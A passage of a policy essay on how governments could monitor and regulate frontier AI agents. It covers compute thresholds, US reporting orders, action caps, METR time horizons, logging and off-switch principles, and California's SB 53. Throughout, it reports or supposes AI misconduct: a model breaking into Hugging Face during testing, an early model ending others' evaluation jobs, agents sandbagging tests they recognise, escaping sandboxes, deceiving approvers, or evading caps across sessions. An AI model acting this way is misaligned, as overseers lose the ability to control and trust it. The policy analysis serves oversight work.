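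The two indices measure only public disclosure, so a blank field does not prove that a developer skipped a test, and officials may have unpublished information. The indices do show that a government relying on published documents would know little about how developers test most agents.

### Models at work before release

The Agent Index covers only products that the public can use, so it leaves out the models that companies keep to themselves, which may be the most capable. Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, explains in *AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo et al., 2025) why a developer would use its best model internally first. AI researchers are its scarcest and most valuable staff. A model that does part of their work helps build a better model, which can do more of it, and the leading company pulls further ahead. That company may then sell less of its best technology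 so that competitors can't use it to catch up.

Stix and colleagues fear that a model with hidden goals could help design its successors without anyone noticing, and that a company could gather great power out of public view. They recommend that developers write a safety report before using a powerful model internally, and share it with selected staff and government agencies. Their evidence at the time was mostly forecasts by company leaders and a few figures, such as Google's use of AI to generate more than a quarter of its new code. They conceded that outsiders knew very little about internal use.

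In interviews for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), 20 people gave a clear answer on whether developers would release models capable of AI research. Half expected developers to keep the models internal, and a fifth expected public release. One interviewee thought companies would use their strongest model to train cheaper ones and sell only those. Interviewees also named pressures towards openness, including the need to earn money, leaks by insiders and a culture of boasting.

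OpenAI was both secretive and boastful about its work in mathematics in 2026. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) describes how the company ran an internal model on ten research-level problems in February. In August, it announced that an internal version of its next model, Astra, had solved ten problems that had each been open for at least a decade. The solutions came with computer-checked proofs and cost about $2,000 in computing, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI says its next model, Astra, has solved ten open problems*.

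Each time, the public learned what the model could do when OpenAI chose to announce it. Mathematical ability is also unusually easy for outsiders to verify, because they can check a proof without seeing the model that wrote it. They have no comparable way to check whether a model can deceive its overseers or plan weeks ahead, and a company has less reason to publicize those abilities.

Government tests before release would close only part of this gap. The Decoder reported that Astra was likely to be the first model to go through a planned US framework, under which developers would submit models to the federal government before public release. Officials would then see a model before customers did, but possibly after months of internal use. They might never see models that developers don't plan to release. During an evaluation in 2026, an OpenAI model broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers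 share AI models. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI said the model was an internal prototype that it had never meant to release.

### Trade secrets and leaks

If a government held detailed knowledge of frontier models, spies and competitors would have another place to steal it from. To reduce this risk, Anderljung and colleagues advised regulators to demand only information that is clearly necessary, limit how long they keep it, and show it to few people.

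This advice is hard to reconcile with Bengio and colleagues' call for "comprehensive insight". Dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, so a regulator that asks only for what it already knows it needs may miss them. On-site access eases the conflict because auditors can study a model on the developer's computers, and the agency only has to store their findings. Stix and colleagues suggest that companies tell the government about their internal models in return for energy supplies and better protection against theft.

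Companies may also worry about what the government itself would do with their secrets. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, a research fellow at the Mercatus Center, a market-oriented think tank, argues that companies need to trust that no regulator, including one in another agency, will use the information against them. Ball believes that a neutral private body could earn this trust more easily, and gives the example of the Frontier Model Forum, which in 2025 announced an agreement between companies to share information. But the Forum's members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, so although it may be neutral between those competitors, it is harder to see it as neutral between the industry and the public.

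### Whether officials could use the knowledge

Governments might get the information and still fail to understand it. Ball cites the Bureau of Industry and Security, the agency that enforces American export controls on AI chips. Both parties in Congress often supported the controls, yet the agency lacked the money to enforce them properly and worked with outdated computer systems. Ball expects a federal AI regulator to have similar trouble and to be slow to adopt AI, which it would need for its work.

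Bengio and colleagues themselves doubted whether governments could build the necessary expertise quickly, so they proposed putting the burden of proof on developers through safety cases, which the aviation and medical device industries already use. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system will stay within acceptable limits. The developer of a planning agent might claim that the agent cannot switch off the software that monitors it, describe the tests behind this claim, and state what result would prove it wrong. Government experts and outside auditors would then look for that result.

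The developer does most of the work of preparing a safety case, but officials must still be able to recognise a bad argument. Otherwise they would be like the bank regulators who received banks' risk models under Basel II and could not judge them. Officials also lack good tools for measuring what AI systems can do. *The Closing Window* supports government tracking of AI but concedes that benchmarks often miss important capabilities.

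There are also reasons to be optimistic about expertise within government. NIST tested facial recognition on a large scale, and Ball acknowledges that the AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States had, by most accounts, recruited capable staff. Whittlestone and Clark recommended that governments begin with small pilot projects and hire outside specialists for some of the work, but keep control of the data and choose the questions themselves. Officials would gain skills they could use elsewhere in government.

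### Private regulators as an alternative

Ball agrees with Anderljung and colleagues that a regulator who knows less than the companies is easily captured, meaning it starts to serve the interests of those it regulates. Anderljung and colleagues conclude that governments should hire more experts and protect their independence, for instance by making officials wait before they take jobs with companies they have regulated. Ball concludes that a single government regulator is a bad idea, because AI developers would try to influence it, and lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose work AI threatens could lobby it to hold the technology back.

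Ball instead proposes a market in regulation. A legislature would create a public commission to license several private regulators, each with its own safety standards. Developers could choose to join one, which would audit them every year. In return, people harmed by someone's misuse of a model could not sue its developer for damages unless the developer had been reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent.

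Competition is meant to keep the private regulators efficient and inventive, but it could also reward the most lenient one. To discourage this, the commission could revoke a negligent regulator's licence, and every developer that regulator had certified would lose its legal protection at once. Ball admits that this is a blunt instrument. If one private regulator had certified most of the leading developers, a commission would probably hesitate to use it, because doing so would expose all of them to lawsuits over one company's failure.

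Whittlestone and Clark predicted in 2021 that, if governments did not build their own monitoring, private companies would fund schemes that served "narrow commercial interests". Anderljung and colleagues valued private efforts to gather information about AI but did not consider them a substitute for a regulator's own. Ball can reply that a public commission would supervise the private regulators, and that they would have to show their independence from the industry to get a licence. Ball acknowledges, however, that much of the expertise would have to come from that same industry. Possible remedies include making staff sell their shares in AI companies and limiting the proportion who have worked for one.

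The two camps overlap more than this suggests. Ball's main inspirations include *Regulatory Markets*, a paper by Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark. Clark called for government monitoring in 2021, and Hadfield contributed to both the 2023 and the 2024 papers. Ball also wants developers to give the government models to test for national security risks before release.

The scheme's weakest point is that the commission would mainly learn about the private regulators, while detailed knowledge of the models would stay with those regulators and the developers. Yet the commission would have to understand the models a private regulator had certified to decide whether that regulator had been negligent. Private regulation therefore reduces but does not remove a government's need for expertise. Because the scheme is voluntary, a developer could also stay outside it and accept the risk of lawsuits.

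Developers of planning agents have even less incentive to join, because the legal protection covers only misuse by other people. Ball thinks a developer should remain liable if its model escapes from a test and starts defrauding strangers on its own. Ball's scheme does improve on rules that begin at release by regulating whole companies instead of single models, so a private auditor could examine the models a developer uses internally as well as those it sells.

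## The US rule that made developers report large training runs

For about a year, American developers had to report to the federal government on a model long before they released it. President Biden created this requirement in October 2023 with Executive Order 14110. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, before the Commerce Department had finished the regulation that would have made the reports routine.

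### What developers had to report

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president demand information from companies to judge whether American industry can support national defence. The order gave the Commerce Department 90 days to start requiring reports from companies that were developing a "dual-use foundation model" or had shown that they intended to. The term covers large general-purpose models that could pose a serious risk to security, the economy or public health.

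The order (Federal Register, 2023) required companies to describe their current and planned training, state who held the model's weights, and explain how they protected both from attack. They also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers deliberately try to bring out harmful behaviour. Until NIST published guidance on such tests, the results had to cover help with biological weapons, the discovery and exploitation of software flaws, the use of software tools to affect real or virtual events, and self-replication. Tool use and self-replication are relevant to agents as well as to misuse, since an agent acts through tools and might copy itself to another computer to avoid a shutdown. But companies did not have to test how far ahead a model plans.

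Until Commerce set its own thresholds, the duty applied to any model trained with more than $10^{26}$ operations, or $10^{23}$ if the training data were mainly biological sequences. Anyone who acquired a computing cluster that could in theory perform $10^{20}$ operations per second also had to report its location and total computing power. At that speed, a cluster would reach $10^{26}$ operations in just under 12 days, though real training runs are slower because chips never work at their theoretical maximum. The cluster reports would therefore have shown officials who could train a reportable model, even if the owner had announced no plan to do so.

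Commerce sent a mandatory survey to companies on 26 January 2024. Major developers and computing providers had answered it by September, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini's *Commerce Proposes New Reporting Requirement for Advanced AI Developers*. Their answers remain secret because the Act forbids officials to publish such information unless the president decides that withholding it would be contrary to national defence. In September 2024 Commerce estimated only that between zero and 15 companies exceeded the thresholds, and it noted that all or virtually all models then in use fell below the $10^{26}$ threshold. Confidentiality protects trade secrets, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether officials learned anything useful.

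### A proposal for quarterly reports

Commerce's Bureau of Industry and Security wanted to turn this survey into a permanent system. In *Commerce Proposes Reporting Requirements for Frontier AI Developers and Compute Providers* (2024), the Bureau described the January survey as a pilot. Under the proposed rule, published in the Federal Register (2024), a company would email the Bureau every quarter about any training run above $10^{26}$ operations that it was conducting or planned to conduct within six months. The Bureau would reply with questions, and the company would have 30 days to answer. If the answers were unclear, the Bureau could ask again and expect a reply within a week. A company with nothing further to report would have to confirm this for seven more quarters.

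A notice due on 15 April would cover plans up to 15 October. If a company intended to start training in September, officials could have its answers months before the run began. But a company that decided in late April to start in May would not have to mention the run until 15 July, and its answers might arrive only at the end of August. Frontier runs usually take long preparation, so most would probably have appeared in a notice before they started. Such a notice would have come much earlier in development than Anthropic's briefings on Mythos Preview, which it gave once the model existed.

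Officials would have relied on the companies for all of this. The proposed rule included no government tests or inspections, although the Act lets the government inspect a company's records and premises. The rule also would not have let the Bureau stop a training run, so an official who read about an alarming plan could only have asked more questions.

Because the Defense Production Act concerns industrial supply, the Bureau had to explain why military manufacturers needed reliable AI models. It also suggested that the reports might show where the government should stimulate development. A brief from the Mercatus Center argued that the order stretched the Act beyond its intended scope to regulate AI. The Bureau could reply that the Act expressly allows it to gather information for studies of American industry. This is a good defence of a survey, but it would have been a weaker defence of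 a rule that restricted training. The revocation made the dispute moot.

### A voluntary replacement

On 20 January 2025, Trump's first day back in office, *Executive Order 14148* (2025) revoked the order along with many others. The reporting rule was still a proposal, and Commerce never completed it.

The federal government returned to the subject on 2 June 2026, two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. *Executive Order 14409* (Federal Register, 2026) directs agencies to design a framework under which developers can let the government examine a model before its release. The framework applies to "covered frontier models", which the director of the National Security Agency identifies using a classified test of hacking ability.

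| | 2023 order and proposed rule | 2026 order |
|---|---|---|
| Participation | Mandatory | Voluntary |
| What brings a model in | More than $10^{26}$ training operations | Hacking ability |
| When officials learn of it | Up to six months before training | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners get the model, or earlier if the developer asks whether it is covered |
| What they receive | Written answers and the company's own test results | Access to the model |
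| Power to stop the model | None | None, and the order rules out mandatory licensing |

Access to the model is more useful to officials than written answers because they can run their own tests. However, the 30 days count back from a planned release, and a purely internal model has no planned release. The framework would also not cover a model that plans well but is poor at hacking.

The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) warns of gaps if major developers decline to take part, if the criteria are too narrow, or if 30 days is too short to find the risks. It also describes a shift in federal policy from AI safety, such as making models follow human values, to security against threats such as cyberattacks. The administration finished the framework in August but did not publish it. In October, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s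 New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (Conner, 2026) noted that outsiders still did not know which models the framework covered.

### Why regulators chose training compute

A regulator that wants to monitor the riskiest models has to identify them, preferably before they are built. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) explains why training compute seemed to make this possible. Large training runs need scarce chips and a great deal of energy, so officials can see who is preparing one by tracking who obtains these resources. Researchers had also found scaling laws, which roughly predict a model's performance from the amount of computation and data used to train it. A regulator could therefore estimate from a company's plans how big an advance to expect.

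Few companies can afford such runs. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) estimates that each of them could do only one or two a year, so a compute threshold puts little burden on the rest of the industry.

A standard formula estimates the compute used in pretraining, the long first phase in which a language model learns to predict text:

$$C \approx 6ND$$

Here $C$ is the number of operations, often counted in FLOP (floating-point operations), $N$ is the number of parameters (the adjustable numbers in the model), and $D$ is the number of tokens (the short pieces of text the model learns from). Processing one token takes about two operations per parameter, one multiplication and one addition. Working out how to adjust the model then takes about four more per parameter.

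Take a model with 400 billion parameters that a company trains on 15 trillion tokens:

$$6 \times (4\times10^{11}) \times (1.5\times10^{13}) = 3.6\times10^{25}$$

This is more than three times the European Union's threshold of $10^{25}$, above which developers have extra duties, but about a third of the American one. To reach $10^{26}$ with the same number of parameters, the company would need about 42 trillion tokens. The company has to choose the number of parameters and tokens before training starts, so it can tell a regulator in advance whether the model will exceed the threshold.

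However, a fixed threshold soon covers more models as training compute grows, so the 2023 order told Commerce to update the thresholds regularly. The research group Epoch AI estimated that the compute used to pretrain language models grew about fivefold a year from 2020 to 2024. At that rate, a company would go from training runs of $3.6\times10^{25}$ operations to $10^{26}$ in about eight months.

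### What the compute figure leaves out

The formula does not measure what a model has learned to pursue. If a developer raises an agent's discount factor $\gamma$ from 0.9 to 0.99, each training step still takes the same number of operations. Two models trained with the same amount of compute can therefore have very different planning horizons.

The $6ND$ estimate leaves out reinforcement learning after pretraining, which gives an agent much of its skill at long tasks. According to *A Theory of Inference Compute Scaling* (2025), training a model to make good use of longer reasoning can improve its performance a lot with little computation. A developer could therefore turn a text predictor into a much better planner while barely changing its total training compute.

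The Bureau's definition of training included reinforcement learning from human feedback, but its wording could have let some large training efforts go unreported. The 2023 order counted all the computation used to train a model, whereas the proposed rule counted the computation in a "training run". Suppose a developer used $9\times10^{25}$ operations for pretraining and $2\times10^{25}$ for reinforcement learning some months later. The total of $1.1\times10^{26}$ is above the order's threshold, but under the proposed rule the developer might have argued that these were two runs, each too small to report.

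Computation at the time of use, called inference, can also lengthen what a model does. A model may reason for longer before it acts, or try many solutions and keep the best. Ord (2025), in *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance*, gives a rule of thumb for comparing this with a larger training run. If users spend $k$ times the usual computation on a task, the model performs roughly as if its developer had trained it with $C_{\text{eff}}$ operations, where

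$$\log_{10} C_{\text{eff}} = \log_{10} C + 0.7\,\log_{10} k$$

In Ord's example, a model trained with $10^{24}$ operations gets 10,000 times the usual computation and performs about as well as one trained with $10^{27}$. The 400-billion-parameter model would need only ten times the usual computation to perform like a model trained with about $1.8\times10^{26}$ operations, well above the US reporting threshold. The studies behind the rule support values between 0.5 and 1 in place of 0.7, and even at 0.5 the model would perform like one trained with slightly more computation than the threshold.

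Ord warns against relying too much on this formula, because the benefit depends on the task and many techniques stop helping at some point. Extra computation helps most with tasks whose answers are easy to check, such as programming, and with tasks that take people a long time. It can also help with tasks that have many steps. Companies sell agents for these tasks, so training compute is likely to understate a model's abilities most on the tasks that matter for planning.

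Ansari (2026) argues in *Beyond Training* that software can turn a modest model into a powerful agent by giving it tools, a lasting memory and repeated chances to act, and that the resulting ability belongs to the software as much as to the model. For example, an official could not have predicted from Claude Fable 5.2's training compute that someone would have the model coordinate subagents to build an operating system. The company that builds such software often did not train the model, so a duty on the model's developer may not apply to it. Ansari found that none of the compute thresholds in the American order, the European Union's AI Act or Britain's emerging rules attached any duty to inference.

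Caputo and Ord both wrote in early 2025, when several companies were reportedly disappointed with their largest pretraining runs. Caputo thought regulation might soon rest on an outdated picture of AI progress. But a regulator who relies on compute can misjudge models even if larger pretraining runs keep making them better, because developers can improve those models too with reinforcement learning, more inference and better software.

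### The case for compute as a first filter

Defenders of compute thresholds accept most of this criticism. In *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (2025), Matteo Pistillo and Pablo Villalobos argue that laws use training compute mainly because it is an easy, if imperfect, way to identify potentially dangerous systems in advance. A threshold used this way only determines which models officials examine more closely. Ansari also considers compute a useful first screen, but thinks it cannot regulate what happens after training.

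In 2026 the most capable agents came from a few frontier developers that could also afford the largest training runs. A compute threshold would therefore lead officials to most of the right companies, but it would not identify which of a company's models was the best planner. The main danger is that a developer below the threshold could produce a capable planner by retraining someone else's model or by distillation, in which a small model learns to reproduce the performance of a larger one.

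Ord suggests that a regulator could keep the $10^{26}$ line and add a lower one, perhaps at $10^{24}$, for models whose later training lets them benefit from large amounts of inference. The 400-billion-parameter model would then have to be reported if it had received such training. But officials would have to decide which kinds of training count, and companies could dispute that decision more easily than a number of operations. Ord sees a bigger problem with adding inference to the threshold itself. A developer knows $N$ and $D$ before training begins, but users decide how much computation to spend on each task, so the same model could be above the line for one customer and below it for another.

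Another option is to monitor inference directly. Cloud companies already know who rents their computers and could keep records of unusually heavy use. Ansari examined 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that major providers already had the basic technology for 15 of them. The methods work best when the company running the model cooperates, and none was adequate against a company with the resources of a state. Monitoring individual requests intrudes on users' privacy far more than counting the operations in a training run. Other proposals would regulate agents by their actions or by the length of the tasks they can do.

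Officials could also use the compute threshold to choose which companies to question, and then ask about planning. *Policy proposal would require firms to disclose how they use AI to develop new models* (DiMolfetta, 2026) describes a plan from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation that would give the government a closer look at AI's role in building new models. The Bureau's 2024 proposal would have allowed similar questions, since it let officials request any information about a model's safety and reliability. They could have asked what a company rewarded during training and how long its agents worked without supervision, but the proposal did not require them to ask about either.

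## Proposals to regulate agents by how long they act on their own

A law could also limit agents' unsupervised work directly, without first selecting companies by their training compute. *AI Agents Should be Regulated* (Osogami, 2025) proposes capping the number of actions an agent may take in a row before a person has to step in, however the developer built the agent. Osogami, a researcher at IBM in Tokyo, would keep compute thresholds as part of a wider system, but thinks they miss agents that get most of their ability from reasoning during use.

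### Counting actions

Osogami wants to prevent human extinction and other irreversible catastrophes, and begins with the risk of single actions. A developer decides which actions its agent can take, so it can exclude any that are dangerous in themselves, such as launching a nuclear weapon. The remaining actions, such as writing a document or searching the web, are normally harmless, and a few in a row add little risk. But nobody can be sure that thousands or millions of actions are safe when a capable system has chosen them all to serve one goal.

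Researchers who work on safe reinforcement learning usually ask whether an action is safe in the current state of the world. If an agent takes action $a_t$ in state $s_t$, the next state is $s_{t+1}$ with probability $p(s_{t+1}\mid s_t,a_t)$, and the designer marks certain states as off limits. This works for a robot in a small room, where the designer can list every position. An agent on the internet sees very little of the world around it, and nobody knows which states would lead to a catastrophe that has never happened. The agent's own actions are much easier to observe. Osogami therefore leaves out the states and judges only the sequence of actions:

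$$(a_0, a_1, \ldots, a_{T-1})$$

A sequence of actions is "acceptable" if it carries a low risk of catastrophe from any normal starting point, and "strongly acceptable" if that risk is very low. The simplest version of the rule limits only the length of a sequence. Once experience shows that every sequence of up to $T-1$ actions is strongly acceptable, agents may take $T$ actions in a row. If nothing goes wrong for long enough, sequences of $T$ actions also count as strongly acceptable, and the cap rises to $T+1$.

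This reasoning assumes that no single action can turn a safe situation into a catastrophe, and that shorter sequences always leave the world in a safe situation. Osogami concedes that only experience can support these assumptions. But an agent with just ten possible actions can produce $10^{50}$ different 50-step sequences, so even years of safe use would cover almost none of them. An agent that behaved well until its 500th action would also have a record of safe behavior at every cap below 500. The cap would still limit how much such an agent could do before someone checked its work.

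When several agents work together, Osogami would apply the cap to the total number of actions in their action graph, the network formed when one agent's results feed into another's work. A central controller can keep this count, but agents without one would have to report their actions to one another. Osogami has no solution for agents that contribute to the same outcome by chance.

### Two agents under a cap

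Before deployment, the company would send the regulator a list of the actions the agent may take unaided, a proposed cap with an explanation of how the company counts actions, and evidence that sequences shorter than the cap are safe. The regulator could then refuse permission, a power the Commerce Department would not have had under its reporting rule. Unlike a ban on long-term planning agents, this approach would not require the regulator to know the agent's reward or discount factor. Osogami suggests counting only actions with tangible effects, such as sending a message to a person or calling another program, and ignoring the text a model produces while it reasons.

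Suppose two agents arrange the same family reunion. Each needs 1,080 actions and takes one every 20 seconds, so the job takes six hours. One agent asks the organiser for approval after every five actions, and the other works unattended. Under a cap of 50 actions without approval, the agent that asks always complies, while the unattended agent has to stop after less than 17 minutes. Splitting the work among ten subagents with 108 actions each would not help, because their actions form a single graph of 1,080.

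However, the agent that asks for approval must do so 216 times. By the hundredth request, the organiser is probably clicking "yes" without reading, so most of the work goes unsupervised even though the agent has followed the rule.

The cap would also rise slowly. If regulators wanted one day of evidence for each extra action, raising the cap from 50 to 1,080 would take almost three years. Osogami intends the rule to slow agents down, but a regulator under pressure from industry would probably allow larger increases on weaker evidence.

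Defining a single action is a harder problem. Osogami thinks that an agent isn't ready for deployment if nobody can ensure that each of its possible actions is safe. On a strict reading, this would keep many coding agents off the market whatever their cap, because an agent that can run any command might delete a company's database in one step. On a looser reading, a developer could count "run this program" as one action, even if the program contains a thousand commands. Osogami would let companies define their own actions and explain the definition to the regulator. A workable law would need a common definition, or two companies could report very different counts for the same work.

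### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon also concerns length, but it measures a model's ability rather than limiting what an agent may do, as a cap does. The non-profit first pays skilled professionals to attempt its tasks, which are mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. For most tasks, the length is the geometric mean of the times people took when they succeeded. Where it lacks reliable times, METR uses expert estimates or times from its own quality checks. An agent then attempts each task six times, and reviewers look for cheating.

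METR next fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the task's length. According to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*, the curve is a logistic regression on the logarithm of human time, which one can write as

$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}}$$

Here $t$ is the time a person needs, $\beta$ sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and $h$ is the 50% time horizon, the value of $t$ at which the formula gives exactly one half. If $\beta$ is 1, chosen here for simple arithmetic, a model with a 12-hour horizon would succeed 80% of the time on three-hour tasks, and 99% of the time only on tasks of about seven minutes. METR does not publish a 99% horizon because measuring one would take many more very short tasks.

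The table shows how quickly the 50% horizon has grown. The figures come from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), and *Misplaced panic over AI progress* (Marcus).

| Model | Release | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 4 minutes |
| o1 | December 2024 | 40 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 3 hours |
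| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | About 5 hours |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | About 12 hours (95% interval: 5.3 to 66 hours) |
| Claude Mythos Preview | April 2026 | About 16 hours, the limit of reliable measurement |

The interval for Opus 4.6 is so wide because the model solved some of METR's hardest tasks. To find where a model starts to fail, METR needs enough tasks that the model can't solve, and in January METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged set had few of these left for the newest models. Cotra, who works at METR, also points out that long tasks are more likely than short ones to have estimated human times instead of measured ones.

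In November 2026 METR published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but models did worse on work that called for judgment. For example, METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful.

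A time horizon measures how long the tasks a model can complete would take a person, not how long an agent works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so a model might finish an eight-hour task in an hour or two. A model can also run for much longer than its horizon. In *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, Rodriguez recalls Anthropic announcing in late 2025 that Claude could work for more than 30 hours without a person stepping in. At the start of 2026, the longest horizon METR had measured was about five hours. The two reunion agents, one taking five actions in a row and the other 1,080, could run on the same model and so have the same time horizon.

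### Could a law use the time horizon?

METR presents the time horizon as a research measure and does not propose it as a legal trigger. Osogami's cap does not use it. A legislature could still adopt it, for instance by requiring a report on every model with a horizon above eight hours. This would give the legislature a better indicator of an agent's skill at long tasks than training compute.

Such a law would be hard to apply. The interval around Opus 4.6's estimated time horizon includes the eight-hour threshold, so neither Anthropic nor a regulator could have said with confidence whether the law covered it. A developer can calculate training compute before training begins, but METR can only test a model that exists, and a full test takes at least one or two weeks. A model that recognised the test might also deliberately perform below its ability.

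The threshold would also soon cover many more models. Newsroom America describes the horizon as doubling every four months, while Cotra estimates a little less than two doublings a year from 2019 to 2025. At the faster rate, a one-hour horizon grows to eight hours in a year.

Critics also question the measure. Witkin argues in *Against the METR graph* that the tasks are contrived and the sample of people is small and biased. METR accepts part of this criticism, since its tasks are tidier than ordinary work and agents do much worse when people judge the whole result than when software checks it. Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the benchmark with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. From June to October, the length of task that OpenAI's models could complete in the company's own work with 80% success grew far more slowly than METR's trend would suggest.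 Regulators who base a law on METR's tasks might therefore overestimate how well agents handle messy work.

Marcus objects that success half the time is a low bar. The objection matters more to an employer who wants reliable work than to a regulator who worries about a dangerous action that an agent can attempt repeatedly. If an agent has a 20% chance of breaking out of a sealed computer, and its attempts are independent, it has a 67% chance of at least one success in five tries. The risk then depends on whether someone notices the failures and stops the agent.

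### Rules for agents at work

Other proposals would let people follow and control an agent while it works. In *Visibility into AI Agents* (2024), Alan Chan and colleagues examined agent identifiers, real-time monitoring, and activity logs as ways to do this. They also considered how these measures could threaten privacy and give power to whoever holds the information.

By 2026 companies had started to build these measures into their products. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) has a companion report that describes the state of the field and lists ten principles for managing the risks of agents. More than 100 people from 13 countries contributed to the consensus, including staff of frontier developers and government safety institutes. It has no legal force, but a legislature could turn several of the principles into legal duties.

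One principle is that each agent should have a verifiable identifier that shows who authorised it. A landlord who receives a booking could then check which agent sent it and for whom. ChatGPT's agent already signs its web requests cryptographically so that websites can recognise them. China's internet regulator has called for a central platform where people can look up an agent's developer and declared capabilities. This would at least let a government see which agents exist. Identifiers are harder to manage for subagents that a controller creates and deletes within minutes.

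Logs should record which tools an agent used, what it sent them and what they returned, in a form that reveals tampering. Casper and Mindermann also want logs to include the agent's plans, including those it rejected. These could help an investigator tell whether a harmful step was a mistake or part of a longer strategy. But research at Anthropic found that a model's written reasoning does not always reflect how it reached its answer. Logs also contain private information about users, so a large store of them would attract thieves.

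Under the principle of least privilege, an agent gets only the access that its current task needs. An agent planning a family reunion, for example, could read replies from relatives but no other mail, and would need new permission to spend more than the deposit. Developers need to restrict an agent's access to both files and the network, because an agent with free use of one can get around limits on the other.

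People must also be able to interrupt an agent with a switch that it cannot reach. Osogami suggests that an agent could count its own actions and shut itself down at the cap. That is risky if the agent has a reason to keep going, so separate software should keep the count. People may also stop an agent too late. Google Cloud has proposed grouping an agent's actions so that people can undo them together, but some actions cannot be undone, such as sending emails that the recipients have already read.

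Casper and Mindermann accept that people cannot approve every action in a long task. Singapore's framework for agents calls for approval before high-stakes or irreversible actions, when an agent behaves unusually, and at any other point the user has chosen. The reunion agent might ask only twice, before signing the rental contract and before paying the deposit, and two requests are much easier to take seriously than 216. Anthropic's data on real use show that experienced users approve actions automatically more often than beginners, but also interrupt the agent more often.

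Approval based on risk has the opposite weakness to Osogami's cap. It can catch one dangerous payment, but a harmful plan made up of small, ordinary steps might never trigger a request for approval. A cap would interrupt that plan, though the person reviewing the latest 50 steps might not understand what they were leading to. Using both would cover more cases than either alone.

The companion report's controls address agents that malfunction or that someone has misused or compromised. They do not address the danger that most concerned the scientists who proposed a ban on long-term planning agents, which is an agent that works exactly as built but pursues the wrong goal. Narrow permissions and an independent off switch would make such an agent less dangerous but would not remove its reason to resist people.

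### The case against full autonomy

Margaret Mitchell and colleagues at the AI company Hugging Face go further in *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025), arguing that developers should not build agents that can write and run their own code beyond limits set in advance. They place these agents at the top of a scale of autonomy and argue that the risks to people grow as users hand over more control. They still see a place for agents that leave people some control.

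This ban would apply to different systems than the *Science* proposal, which covers only planners capable enough to escape human control. Mitchell and colleagues' objection could apply to a weak agent with a payment card, free use of the computer and no supervision, because it could still empty its owner's bank account. A very capable planner that waits for approval might not count as fully autonomous, but Cohen and colleagues would worry that it could deceive the person who approves its plans.

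Mitchell and colleagues disagree with Osogami and with Casper and Mindermann mainly over whether agents can earn more freedom. Osogami's cap can keep rising as long as the evidence is good, and the Singapore companion report supports relaxing approval requirements for agents that prove reliable. Mitchell and colleagues want a level of freedom that no agent may reach. A good record is convincing evidence about ordinary mistakes, since an agent that has booked a thousand houses without an error will probably book the next one correctly, but it is much weaker evidence about an agent that can recognise when people are watching. This weakness supports a fixed ceiling for agents with access to dangerous tools, but it is a poor reason to forbid unattended work on a sealed computer where mistakes do little harm.

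A ban on full autonomy would also have to define how much human control is enough. The organiser who clicks "yes" 216 times has nominal control. The engineer who had Claude Fable 5.2 build an operating system could presumably have stopped it at any time, but could hardly have followed the work of all its subagents.

### Long harmless runs and short harmful ones

An agent that checks a library's catalogue for broken links might take 50,000 actions without endangering anyone. METR would not consider this a long task, because people could divide it into thousands of independent pieces. The early version of Claude Mythos Preview that ended other people's evaluation jobs probably needed only a few commands. Osogami acknowledges that longer sequences of actions are not always more dangerous, and argues only that more of the possible sequences are dangerous as length increases. Setting a separate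 cap for each type of agent, as Osogami suggests, could reduce the number of harmless agents stopped.

Better models may also get more done within the same cap. METR notes that AI agents often need fewer actions than people because they can write a whole program in one go. If next year's model does in 40 actions what this year's does in 400, a cap of 50 will allow work it used to block. The regulator would then have to lower the cap as models improved, but Osogami's method only provides for raising it.

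A company could also stay under a cap by dividing a task. It might end each session after 49 actions, have the agent save its notes, and start a new agent that reads them. In principle, both sessions belong to the same action graph, but an official would have to know about the notes to connect them, and the same plan could continue through hundreds of short sessions. A cap also does not shorten an agent's planning horizon unless training changes what it pursues, so an agent could use its 49 actions to prepare for what its successor will do next week.

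To detect this, a regulator needs the logs, and the company that runs the agent usually holds them. Naam could analyse data from OpenAI and Google, but Anthropic had not released anything as detailed. A law could require companies to keep logs for a set period and let inspectors compare them with the declared cap. It could also require cloud providers to count actions independently. This would work for a business that rents computers, but a developer that runs its own model on its own machines could control both the agent and the only record of its actions.

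## California's law on disclosure by frontier developers

California was the first US state to make frontier developers disclose some of what they know about their models. Its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. The largest developers must publish how they manage catastrophic risks, report serious incidents, and send the state confidential summaries about models they use internally. The Act does not let officials test a model or order a developer to stop using one.

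### The veto of a stricter bill

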